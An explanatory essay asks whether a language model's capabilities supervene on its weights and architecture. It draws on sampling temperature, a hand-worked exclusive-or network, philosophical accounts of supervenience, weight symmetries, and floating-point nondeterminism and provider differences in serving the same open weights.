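# Whether an AI system's capabilities are fixed by its weights and architecture

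## The claim and the parts of an AI system it mentions

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple steps, mostly multiplication and addition. A trained network consists of an *architecture* and *weights*, also called *parameters*. The architecture specifies which numbers to multiply, which to add, and in what order. The weights are numbers used in these calculations, and training adjusts them little by little until the outputs on example inputs are close to the desired ones. After training, the weights stay the same unless somebody changes them. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks with a very large number of weights.

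The idea that a network's weights and architecture determine everything it can do is intuitively appealing. The weights are stored in a file. If someone copied that file to a second computer and ran it with the same architecture, it would be very strange if one copy could translate Finnish and the other could not, because there seems to be nothing that could cause the difference. Engineers also talk as if the question were settled when they say "releasing a model" to mean publishing the file and "stealing a model" to mean copying it.

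The AI system a person uses in a chat window includes much more than weights and an architecture, and some of the other parts greatly affect its output.

### One request through a language model

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of someone who types "So long and thanks for" and wants the text continued.

The network takes numbers as input, so separate software called the *tokenizer* first splits the text into *tokens* (words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary) and replaces each with its number in that vocabulary. The network then processes the list of numbers once, from input to output, in a *forward pass*. Its only output is one score, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The weights and architecture together define the mathematical function from lists of tokens to lists of scores, called the *core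 function*.

Getting from scores to a word takes further choices. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities, and in the textbook's illustration "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A *sampling* rule then picks one token. The greedy rule always takes the most probable; other rules draw at random, either from the whole vocabulary or only from the likeliest part of it. Most of them also use a *temperature*, a number T that divides every score before the conversion. If s(w) is the score of token w, then, as the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture defines it,

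P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(v)/T), with the sum running over all tokens v.

Changing the temperature changes the probabilities but not the weights. If the four probabilities above are for a temperature of 1, then at 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to about 0.58 and the probability of "that" drops to 0.02. At 2, the two are closer together, at about 0.35 and 0.15. In an example from the notes for Stanford CS324, a course on language models, the continuation of "the mouse ate" is "the cheese" at temperature 0, while the continuations at temperature 1 include "its house" and "my homework".

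Suppose the rule picks "all". The software adds it to the end of the text and sends the longer text through the network again, and this time "the" ranks highest. This repeats until a stopping condition is met. Each forward pass can take in only a limited number of tokens, called the *context window*, so in a long exchange some of the text eventually has to be left out.

The *prompt* is the text that goes in at the start. In a commercial product it is usually longer than what the user typed, because the provider puts its own instructions, the *system prompt*, in front. The *harness*, or scaffolding, is the software that assembles the prompt and calls the network repeatedly. It may also filter the answers, run code the network writes, look things up on the web, or store notes from one call to the next. The *background conditions* are everything besides the core function that somebody has to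 set when a model runs: the tokenizer, the sampling rule, the prompt, the harness, and the budget of time and computation.

Two common ways to get better work out of a model are to improve the prompt and to fine-tune the model. Improving the prompt can mean putting a few solved examples before the question. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this changes only the context and the network's activations, the intermediate numbers of the forward pass, and leaves the weights alone. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller and more specific set of data, and it does change the weights. If weights and architecture fix capabilities, then fine-tuning can give a model a new capability, but a prompt can only bring out capabilities the model already has. People who find the claim attractive may not all accept this consequence.

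### A network small enough to work by hand

People often shorten the claim to "it's all in the weights". A network with nine weights is enough to show that this is wrong. It comes from the textbook *Deep Learning* (2016) by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, and Cinar and Gaussier (2020), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, reproduce it. There are two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two intermediate values and one output:

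h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The function relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights are the multipliers (four 1s in the first two lines, then 1 and −2 in the third) and the added constants (0, −1 and 0). Practitioners often call the constants biases and count them among the weights. The values for inputs of 0 and 1 are as follows.

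| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y | y without relu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The fifth column is *exclusive-or*, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. The last column uses the same nine numbers but leaves out the relu step. The output is then y = (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2 − (x₁ + x₂), which is not exclusive-or.

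Retraining the stripped network would not repair it either. Jurafsky and Martin explain that without a step like relu, two layers W₁x + b₁ and W₂z + b₂ combine into W₂W₁x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), a single layer with different weights, and that any number of layers combine in the same way. The stripped network can therefore only compute functions of the form ax₁ + bx₂ + c. For any such function, the outputs at (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as the outputs at (0,1) and (1,0). For exclusive-or, those sums are 0 and 2, so the network cannot compute it.

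The relu step therefore has to be part of whatever is supposed to fix the network's abilities, and formal definitions include it in the architecture. In *From Neural Networks to Logical Theories* (2025), an architecture consists of the number of layers, their sizes and the activation function (relu, in the example) of each hidden layer, and a particular network is an architecture plus weights and biases. An architecture alone leaves open a class of functions that the network could compute as its weights vary, and the weights pick out one of them. *The capacity of feedforward neural networks* (2019) sets out to measure this class. Changing the −2 in the example to −1 turns exclusive-or into ordinary "or".

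The distinction between weights and architecture is partly a matter of convention. *The Representation Theory of Neural Networks* (2020) compares two layers with identical connections. One layer's weights are learned in training, while the other layer just takes an average, so its weights are constants specified in the architecture. The same number could therefore be classed as a learned weight or as part of the architecture. This doesn't weaken the claim, which refers to weights and architecture together.

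### The argument

Written out, the reasoning behind the claim has four steps.

1. Weights and architecture fix the output distribution for every input.
2. A model's behaviour is nothing beyond its outputs to its inputs.
3. A capability is a pattern in possible behaviour.
4. So weights and architecture fix capabilities.

Weights and architecture fix a model's capabilities if any two models with the same weights and architecture must have the same capabilities. Philosophers call this relation *supervenience*. Someone could accept that capabilities supervene on weights and architecture without knowing how to work out a model's capabilities from its weights.

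Step 1 is more or less plain mathematics as far as the scores are concerned. But it refers to a distribution, and someone has to choose a temperature, which is a background condition, to turn scores into a distribution. So the step either assumes a temperature or should be limited to scores. It also assumes that real computers carry out the recipe exactly as written.

Step 2 fits the exclusive-or network exactly, because a four-row table lists everything the network does with its intended inputs. It fits less well when a harness lets a language model edit files and run programs for an afternoon. The finished program could count as part of the model's behaviour or as belonging to the larger system that contains the model, and that choice determines whether the claim is about the model or the larger system.

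Most of the difficulty comes from the word "possible" in step 3. A capability covers inputs that nobody has tried, and nearly all inputs to a language model are untried. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. The core function determines the scores for each one, although nobody will ever compute more than a tiny fraction of them. If "possible behaviour" means the outputs to all these inputs under one set of background conditions, the conclusion follows. If it also includes what the model would do with a different sampling rule, more steps or better tools, then something other than the weights has to determine the range of conditions.

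### The claim in use

Parts of this argument are decades old. In *Neural Networks* (1996), the physicists Horner and Kühn state only its first step, that once the architecture of a layered network is given, its weights determine the function it implements. They restrict this claim to networks in which signals flow in one direction, and treat networks with feedback loops separately because those have their own dynamics. A language model that receives its own earlier tokens as input also has a loop, but the loop runs through the sampling rule, outside the core function.

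In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) take a language model's name to refer only to its parameters and architecture. They treat the tokenizer, the sampling procedure and the rest of the scaffolding as background conditions. Their reason is that this matches how people already talk. Hardly anyone makes claims about what GPT-4 can do on one particular set of chips, and evaluators constantly change the scaffolding while taking themselves to be testing the same model. (Their analysis of ability depends on whether a model would reliably succeed if it "tried".) They acknowledge that the boundary is largely a convention. On their view, a feature that stays the same across all evaluations may as well count as part of the model, and sufficiently elaborate scaffolding changes the architecture and so makes a new model. This is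 a sensible policy for naming things, but it lets defenders of the claim that weights and architecture fix capabilities protect it by moving the boundary. Whenever a harness adds an ability, they can reply that the harness has made a different model.

Engineers rely on the weaker claim that the right change to a network's weights is enough, other things being equal, to give it a new capability. *WeightCode* (2026) describes programs that depend on this claim. They install a capability in a trained network by working out changes to its weights, after which the network performs the task on its own. When the same program is run on a second network, it works out a new set of changes to suit that network's weights. The weaker claim leaves open whether anything besides weights and architecture matters, and the method suggests that networks with quite different weights can have the same capability.

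The clearest early statement of the whole claim is in Gmeiner's (2012) mathematical paper *Properties of Persistent Mutual Information and Emergence*, which looks for a measure of emergence, the appearance of properties in a whole that none of its parts has. One of his examples is a trained network's ability to classify objects, which, he writes, supervenes on the network's structure and weights. He calls this ability only weakly emergent, since complete knowledge of the parts would, at least in theory, fully explain it.

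Gmeiner's reason does not support his conclusion, however. He argues that changing part of the network will change the ability, but supervenience requires the converse, that the ability cannot change unless something in the network does. His premise is also false in general. In the exclusive-or network, doubling both weights that lead into h₁ and halving the weight that leads out of it leaves every output the same. So Gmeiner shows that the claim seemed natural by 2012, but he gives no good argument for it.

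His list of examples includes the freezing of water alongside the neural network. Physicists commonly hold that quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the scale of atoms and electrons, determines the properties of every chemical substance, and Paul Dirac remarked in 1929 that the laws behind all of chemistry were already known. By analogy, weights and architecture would determine a model's capabilities roughly as the quantum-mechanical description of a substance determines its chemistry. But chemists still do experiments, and how a substance behaves in them depends on the temperature, the pressure and what else is in the flask.

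## Supervenience: one set of facts fixing another

The claim that weights and architecture fix a model's capabilities is a supervenience claim. Supervenience is simple to define but easy to overrate, and philosophers have used it for decades, mostly in arguments about whether the brain fixes the mind.

A set of properties A *supervenes* on a set of properties B (the *base*) if no two things can differ in A without also differing in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) introduces the idea with a forger who copies El Greco's painting *A View of Toledo* so exactly that the two canvases match down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same weight and arrangement of colours as the original, but it may sell for a different price, and El Greco did not paint it. The arrangement of colours therefore supervenes on the microphysical details of the canvas.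 The price does not, and whether beauty does is more controversial.

The strength of a supervenience claim depends on whether "can" in this definition refers to mathematical or physical possibility. Two perfect spheres cannot differ in surface area without differing in volume, as a matter of mathematics. Two metals cannot differ in electrical conductivity without differing in thermal conductivity, but only because of a law of nature, the Wiedemann–Franz law, which might have been otherwise. Claims about AI systems can be of either kind. The weights and architecture mathematically determine the scores for a given input. They determine what a computer prints only if the machine also carries out the computation correctly, which depends on physics.

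### Weak, strong, global and local forms

Philosophers make the definition exact with *possible worlds*, which are complete ways everything could have been. Supervenience is *weak* if, within each possible world, any two things that match in B also match in A. It is *strong* if this holds even when the two things are in different worlds. For example, if two people in the same world have asserted exactly the same propositions, either both have said something true or neither has. But someone in a world with different facts could assert the same propositions and be wrong every time. Having said something true therefore supervenes weakly, but not strongly, on what a person has asserted.

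This matters for AI because many capabilities are abilities to get something right. Two copies of a language model may both correctly answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. In a world where Australia had chosen Melbourne as its capital, a third copy would give the same answer under the same conditions and be wrong. So even with all background conditions held fixed, answering correctly supervenes only weakly on weights and architecture, while answering "Canberra" supervenes strongly.

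*Global* supervenience compares whole worlds. If two worlds have the same overall pattern of B-properties, they have the same overall pattern of A-properties. It suits properties that depend on a thing's surroundings. Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, uses the example of a dollar bill. The shapes on the bill supervene on the arrangement of its ink. A good enough counterfeit has the same ink in the same places, so being a real dollar does not supervene on the ink but depends on who printed the bill and where. Supervenience is *local* when the base lies inside the thing, as the ink does.

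The weak, strong and global forms are arguably equivalent when all the properties in A and B are intrinsic, meaning that they depend only on the thing itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Mark Moyer that, in this case, weak supervenience entails strong supervenience. Suppose two things in different worlds match in B but differ in A, so that strong supervenience fails. Now imagine a single world that contains an exact duplicate of each. The duplicates have the same intrinsic properties as the originals, so they also match in B but differ in A, and weak supervenience fails.

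The claim that weights and architecture fix an AI system's capabilities is a claim of strong, local supervenience. It treats a capability as something like how heavy a canvas is, which depends only on the canvas itself. If capabilities are more like the canvas's price, which also depends on things outside the canvas, the claim is false, and further study of the network's internals would not change that.

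### What supervenience does not provide

Bennett points out that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether a woman named Sara is wearing a black T-shirt. The arithmetic can't differ at all, so it can't differ without a difference in the T-shirt. But Sara's clothes explain nothing about arithmetic. Supervenience can also run in both directions. A circle's area supervenes on its radius and its radius on its area, although each can hardly be the source of the other. Bennett cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn's remark that supervenience is usually uninteresting by itself, and that the interesting thing is why it holds.

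Supervenience is also different from reduction, which requires somebody to derive or explain one set of facts from another. Reduction requires supervenience, because if the base facts allowed two different results, nobody could derive or explain either result from them. But on most demanding accounts of reduction, supervenience does not guarantee reduction. For instance, if reduction requires that people be able to know the connection by reasoning alone, supervenience is not enough, even when it holds as a matter of logic.

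Third, if A supervenes on B, some function maps states of B to states of A, but we may not have a usable way to calculate it. We can get a neural network's scores for one input by running the network. There is no similarly easy way to find out whether any input would make it produce a certain sentence, although the weights and architecture determine that too. Similar bases also need not give similar results. In the exclusive-or network, changing a single weight from −2 to −1 produced a different logical function.

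Supervenience is more useful for refuting claims than for supporting them. Reduction requires supervenience, so a proposed reduction fails if even one pair of things matches in the base but differs in the result. Philosophers of mind have argued this way using imaginary "zombies", which are physically identical to conscious people but have no experiences. Here the pair would be two systems with the same weights and architecture but different capabilities. Such systems are much easier to find than zombies, though people can still disagree about whether they really differ in capability.

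### The core function

The first step of the argument was that weights and architecture fix the output distribution for every input. The proof for the scores is short.

Two networks with the same architecture and the same weights have the same core function. If both receive the same input, the first step of the recipe combines the same numbers in the same way, so it gives the same result in each. If the networks have agreed at every step so far, the next step also receives the same numbers and gives the same result. By induction, they agree at the last step, whose results are the scores. This holds for any input.

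If F is the architecture, θ the weights and x the input, the scores are F(θ, x) and depend on nothing else. The proof is nearly trivial because the architecture is by definition the procedure that turns weights and an input into scores, so the proof shows little more than that a function has one value for each set of arguments. It assumes that no step of the procedure involves chance and that the arithmetic is exact. To fix probabilities, the base must also include a temperature.

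### Many settings of the weights, one function

The proof shows that each setting of the weights gives one function, but different settings can give the same function. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) calls two networks *functionally equivalent* if they give the same output for every input, and lists three ways to turn a network into an equivalent one: reordering its parts, flipping signs and rescaling.

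The exclusive-or network is enough to show two of them. Its two *hidden units* are the small calculations that produce the intermediate values h₁ and h₂.

| Setting | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | relu(x₁ + x₂) | relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | h₁ − 2h₂ |
| Units swapped | relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | relu(x₁ + x₂) | −2h₁ + h₂ |
| Second unit rescaled | relu(x₁ + x₂) | relu(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) | h₁ − h₂ |

In the second row the units are swapped, along with their outgoing weights, so the final sum is the same. The third row repeats, for the second unit, the doubling and halving that refuted Gmeiner's premise, but this unit's bias has to double too. For the input (1, 1) this gives h₁ = 2, h₂ = 2 and y = 0, as before, and the other three inputs also give the right outputs. The outgoing weight is now −1. That change alone would have turned exclusive-or into "or", but the doubling compensates for it.

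Any positive number c works in place of two, because relu(cz) = c·relu(z). Multiplying everything that goes into a unit by c and dividing what comes out by c leaves the network's output unchanged, so infinitely many settings of the nine weights compute the same function. Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*, state the rule for any nonzero c, but it fails when c is negative. With c = −1 and z = 1, for example, relu(cz) is 0 but c·relu(z) is −1.

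The architecture determines which of these changes are available. Reordering works with any activation function (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026), but rescaling does not work with tanh, an S-shaped function that maps every number to between −1 and 1. However, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. A layer of three tanh units has 3! = 6 orderings and 2³ = 8 choices of which units to flip, so each setting belongs to a family of 6 × 8 = 48 settings that all compute the same function. For 128 units, Wiese and colleagues put the number at 1.31 × 10²⁵⁴.

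For a network with one hidden layer of tanh units, reordering the units and flipping their signs are the only changes to the weights that leave the function the same, provided that no unit is redundant. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026) prove this known result in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*. A unit is redundant if its incoming or outgoing weights are all zero, or if another unit has the same incoming weights and bias, up to a change of sign. The condition is necessary because a unit whose outgoing weights are zero can have any incoming weights without affecting the output, so the 48 settings become infinitely many. Fefferman proved a similar result for tanh networks with several layers under a list of conditions, and *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) sets out to replace them with minimal ones. So the converse fails only narrowly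 for these networks, since somebody who knew the whole function and the architecture could in principle work out the weights, except for the order and signs of the units.

The weights of a language model can also vary without changing what the model computes. Almost all language models are *transformers*, an architecture whose main component is the *attention head*, which computes how much each token should draw on each of the others. It multiplies the numbers for one token by a *query* matrix and those for another by a *key* matrix, then multiplies the results together. Only the product of the two matrices affects the outcome. If each matrix were a single number, a query weight of 3 and a key weight of 4 would give the same result as 6 and 2. With larger matrices, any invertible change to one can be offset by a change to the other, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025)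 adds that swapping the heads also leaves the output unchanged.

Some recent designs save memory by letting several query matrices share one key matrix. This limits how the weights can change without changing the function, since all the queries in a group must change together. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that, in this design, these shared changes and reorderings account for all the equivalent settings if the matrices have full rank (roughly, no wasted dimensions). These results apply to the attention mechanism, not to a whole language model. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) warns that rescalings that pass through other components, such as the layers that keep numbers within a steady range, may preserve the function only approximately.

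Philosophers speak of *multiple realization* when different bases give rise to the same higher-level property. Their usual example is pain, which might occur in creatures with very different brains. Swapping two hidden units seems to be a relabelling rather than a different realization. Networks that have learned different methods for the same task are better examples. Capabilities are also much coarser than functions, since two models can both translate Finnish well even if they give different scores for every sentence.

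Multiple realization means that an ability can't be identified with one particular list of weights. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists have also concluded from it that the details of any one realization are irrelevant to understanding the ability. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, reject this with an example from chess. A pawn can be a piece of plastic, a coconut or an icon on a screen, so no physical description defines what a pawn is. But someone who didn't know the rules could learn a lot from seeing that all the pieces in the front row have the same size and shape. Similarly, the nine numbers of one exclusive-or network show how that network computes exclusive-or, even though infinitely many other lists would work as well.

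### Fixing a probability instead of an outcome

A chatbot with a temperature above zero can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. The base may have stayed exactly the same in its weights, architecture, prompt and temperature, so the chosen token does not supervene on these things. They do seem to fix how likely each token is, however. Zhang (2025), in *What is Stochastic Supervenience?*, proposes an extended definition for cases of this kind. Ordinary supervenience assigns one result to each base state. In *stochastic supervenience*, each base state b instead has a probability distribution Φ(b) over the possible results:

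Φ: B → Δ(A)

Here B is the set of base states, A is the set of possible results, and Δ(A) is the set of all probability distributions over A. Mathematicians call such an assignment a *Markov kernel*. Suppose a model is completing "I would like a cup of" and has only three tokens to choose from. The probabilities in the first row are invented, and the others follow from them.

| Sampling rule | tea | coffee | water |
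|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each row shows the distribution for one base state, and the weights, architecture and prompt are the same in every row. The last row puts all the probability on one token. If every base state had a distribution like that, Φ would assign one token to each state, which is ordinary supervenience. Zhang therefore presents his definition as an extension that keeps the old one as a limiting case.

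It also makes multiple realization a matter of degree. In a made-up example, Zhang compares two networks that classify pictures as "cat", "dog" or "unsure". For a clear picture of a cat, the first network gives probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and the second gives almost the same, 0.94, 0.04 and 0.02. For a blurred picture, the first gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the second gives 0.42, 0.40 and 0.18. Someone who tested only clear pictures would take the networks for two realizations of the same ability.

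Zhang wants the probabilities to be real features of the world, not just a measure of what somebody doesn't know. He therefore counts them as real if the distribution still covers several outcomes when the same base state is described as finely as the relevant laws allow, and as expressions of ignorance if only one outcome remains.

Ordinary sampling fails this test. Most software chooses tokens with a *pseudo-random generator*, a program that calculates a sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting number called the *seed*. The software can divide the range from 0 to 1 in proportion to the probabilities, so that a number below 0.70 means "tea", one from 0.70 to 0.90 means "coffee" and anything higher means "water". If a certain seed gives 0.83 as its first number, the token will be "coffee" every time anyone runs the model with that seed. The seed is stored in the computer's memory,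 and once the description of the base includes it, the probabilities of "tea", "coffee" and "water" change from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0, 1 and 0.

This is awkward for Zhang, who lists trained generative models among his standard cases of real randomness because they reproduce the observed frequencies so stably. But a pseudo-random generator produces stable frequencies too. Zhang (2026) is more careful in *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences*, where he says that stability alone does not make a distribution objective. He could reply that the seed is separate from the weights and the prompt, not a finer description of them. But the randomness would then be real only because somebody had decided not to count the seed, so it would hardly be the objective chance he wanted.

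A device that draws its numbers from a quantum process might well pass the test. The weights, prompt and temperature would still set the lengths of the stretches, and the device would pick a point. As numbers, the probabilities supervene on the weights, architecture, prompt and temperature in the ordinary sense, whether or not there is any real chance in the world. The first step of the argument depends only on this.

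### The danger of enlarging the base

With the seed added, the base fixes the token and not only the distribution over tokens. One can answer any counterexample to a supervenience claim in the same way, by adding the missing factor to the base. If the prompt makes a difference, one can add the prompt. If a model does better with a web browser, one can add the browser, and then the pages it happened to find.

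If A does not supervene on B, we can always enlarge B until it does. Enlarging a base preserves supervenience, because if things that differ in A always differ in B, they also differ in any larger set that contains B. Every set of properties also supervenes on itself, because nothing can differ in A without differing in A. So A always supervenes on B and A taken together. For example, the price of a painting does not supervene on its molecules, but it may supervene on the molecules, the painter's name and the state of the art market. If it doesn't, adding the price itself to the base guarantees that it will.

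What a supervenience claim implies therefore depends on what its base leaves out. The claim that weights and architecture fix capabilities implies that two systems with the same weights and architecture have the same capabilities, even if they differ in prompt, sampling rule, harness, tools and budget. That could easily be false. Adding all of these factors to the base makes the claim much safer, but then it is hardly about the network any more. Harding and Sharadin's policy on elaborate harnesses enlarges the base in this way.

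Adding facts to the base does not always make a supervenience claim trivial. The claim that weights, architecture, prompt, sampling rule and seed fix the next token includes more facts than the original claim, but it still leaves out the make of the chip and the other requests the computer is handling at the time. Anyone can test it by running the same prompt twice with the same seed.

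## Behaviour: why the same weights can give different outputs

In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a model with public weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at a temperature of zero. This setting amounts to the greedy rule, so the seed has no influence and every run should give the same answer. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

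The runs produced 80 different outputs even though they all used the same weights, architecture, prompt and sampling rule. This doesn't fit step 2 of the argument, which said that a model's behaviour is just the outputs it gives to its inputs. The outputs differed because of how computers add numbers.

### Addition that depends on order

Computers usually store numbers in *floating point*, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. In ordinary arithmetic it makes no difference how one groups the numbers in a sum. In floating point it does:

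(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer has to store 10²⁰ + 0.1, which takes 22 digits. The usual format keeps about 16, so the 0.1 is lost before the subtraction. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 is kept.

The effect also occurs with less extreme numbers. Thinking Machines Lab summed 1, 0.01, 0.00001, 10⁻¹⁰ and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The exact total is zero, but the lab got 102 different results, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero. Language models commonly run at much lower precision, in *BF16*, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits.

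### How other people's requests change an answer

Most of the work in a forward pass is computing long sums, in which the computer multiplies thousands of numbers by weights and adds the results. To save time, a provider's server handles several users' requests together, in a *batch*. It runs them on a chip with many cores that work in parallel, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU).

When the batch is large, there are enough sums to keep every core busy, so each core can do whole sums. When the batch is small, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the *kernel*, the small program that carries out one operation on the chip, may split each sum between several cores and add their partial results at the end. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. One core adding them in order gets 1000, because each 4 is lost to rounding. If one core adds 1000 and 4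 while another adds 4 and 4, their partial results are 1000 and 8, and the total rounds to 1010.

| Method | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One core | 1000 + 4 → 1000, then the same twice more | 1000 |
| Two cores | 1000 + 4 → 1000 and 4 + 4 = 8, then 1000 + 8 → 1010 | 1010 |

The exact answer is 1012. A single core adds the 4s one at a time and loses each to rounding. When two cores share the work, the second core first adds two of the 4s together, and their sum is large enough to change the total.

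A user's scores can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment, but not on what those people write.

Many engineers instead attributed the differences to GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which changes the order in which numbers are added. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives roughly this explanation, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes a passage from the paper to dispute it. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times, the results were identical to the last bit. The lab adds that a language model's forward pass normally contains no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests gives exactly the same answers, but no single user controls that set.

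Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, which is the strongest evidence for this diagnosis. The new kernels are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the improved version of the new kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang, another widely used program for running models, which has adopted the same method.

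The new kernels make the rounding repeatable but do not remove it. The thousand identical answers came from one fixed order of addition, and another fixed order might have produced a thousand copies of a different answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists the GPU model, driver and software library version as other factors that can change the low-level arithmetic.

### One changed token

At temperature zero, a tiny change in the scores usually has no effect because the best token is well ahead of the second, but it can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. All thousand answers about Feynman were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Yuan and colleagues recorded the probabilities at a similar point where another model's outputs diverged. In one run, "know" led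 "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, while in another, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%.

After the fork, the network receives a different text in each run, so it would compute different scores even with perfect arithmetic. A single rounding difference can therefore change the rest of an answer. The runs in the Feynman experiment must have forked many times. The eight "New York City" runs can account for at most eight of the 80 distinct answers, so the other 992 runs must have produced at least 72.

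Both statements about Feynman's birthplace are true, but some forks change whether an answer is right. Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, reasons at length before it answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. When they did the arithmetic in *FP32*, a format with 32 bits per number, the standard deviation was zero.

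The AIME has 30 problems, so 9.15 points is a little under three problems. On a set of 500 maths problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which does not reason at length, varied by 1.92 points on the AIME. Long answers have more near-ties between tokens, where rounding can change which token is chosen. Yuan and colleagues treat the variation as measurement noise and recommend averaging over many random samples or using FP32. That seems right for most purposes, but the variation makes a single score at temperature zero less exact than it looks.

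### One set of weights, several providers

Some developers publish their models' weights, and other companies then run the models for paying customers. In August 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the 2025 AIME on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 32 times at each of several providers. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the median scores and an updated set from five days later, after some providers had made fixes.

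| Provider | 15 August | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Deepinfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |

Microsoft explained that Azure scored low because its servers ran an old version of vLLM, a popular program for running language models. That version ignored the customer's choice of reasoning effort, so the testers asked for "high" and got "medium". CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, so its score almost certainly comes from different weights.

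There were still gaps a year later. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared providers with a reference, its own installation of the official weights. On a test of *tool calls*, the formatted messages a model outputs to make the surrounding software run a tool, some providers of gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, while the reference scored 37%. Some providers of another model, GLM-5.2, cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning, and those with the strictest limits scored at most half as high as the reference on a set of hard science questions. Most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

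The most detailed diagnosis concerns Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 successful tool calls. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match this by running the published weights in vLLM, which at first produced 218. When the engineer assembled the prompt by hand and sent it to the same weights in the same program, most of the failures went away. vLLM had been leaving out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the text instead of replying. Another fault put stray characters into the prompt, and a third made vLLM discard some calls written in a slightly unusual format.

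After repairs, about a thousand calls succeeded (1,007 according to the results table, 971 according to the text). Many of the remaining failures were calls to tools that were not included in the request. Moonshot's service prevents such calls with a component that allows only tokens that fit the tools provided. Its perfect record of valid calls therefore depends partly on other software, so the outputs of the developer's own service don't reflect the weights alone either.

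Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread differences between Moonshot's service and those of other companies, and traces many of the early complaints to incorrect temperature and sampling settings. Moonshot may be biased because it competes with these companies for customers, but the vLLM investigation confirms that software alone can cause a large gap.

In most of the explained cases, the weights received the wrong input or ran under the wrong settings. These differences in background conditions do not change the core function. The explained cases may not be typical, however, because a missing marker is easier to find than a subtle error in arithmetic. *DiFR* (2025) compared five public services running Llama 3.1 8B with a local copy at temperature zero, and some diverged from it much more than others. The cause could have been degraded computation or something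 as harmless as a different prompt format, and the outputs alone were not enough to tell which.

### Faults inside one company

Server faults can make a model's answers worse even when the company that developed the model runs it. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three faults in the company's servers.

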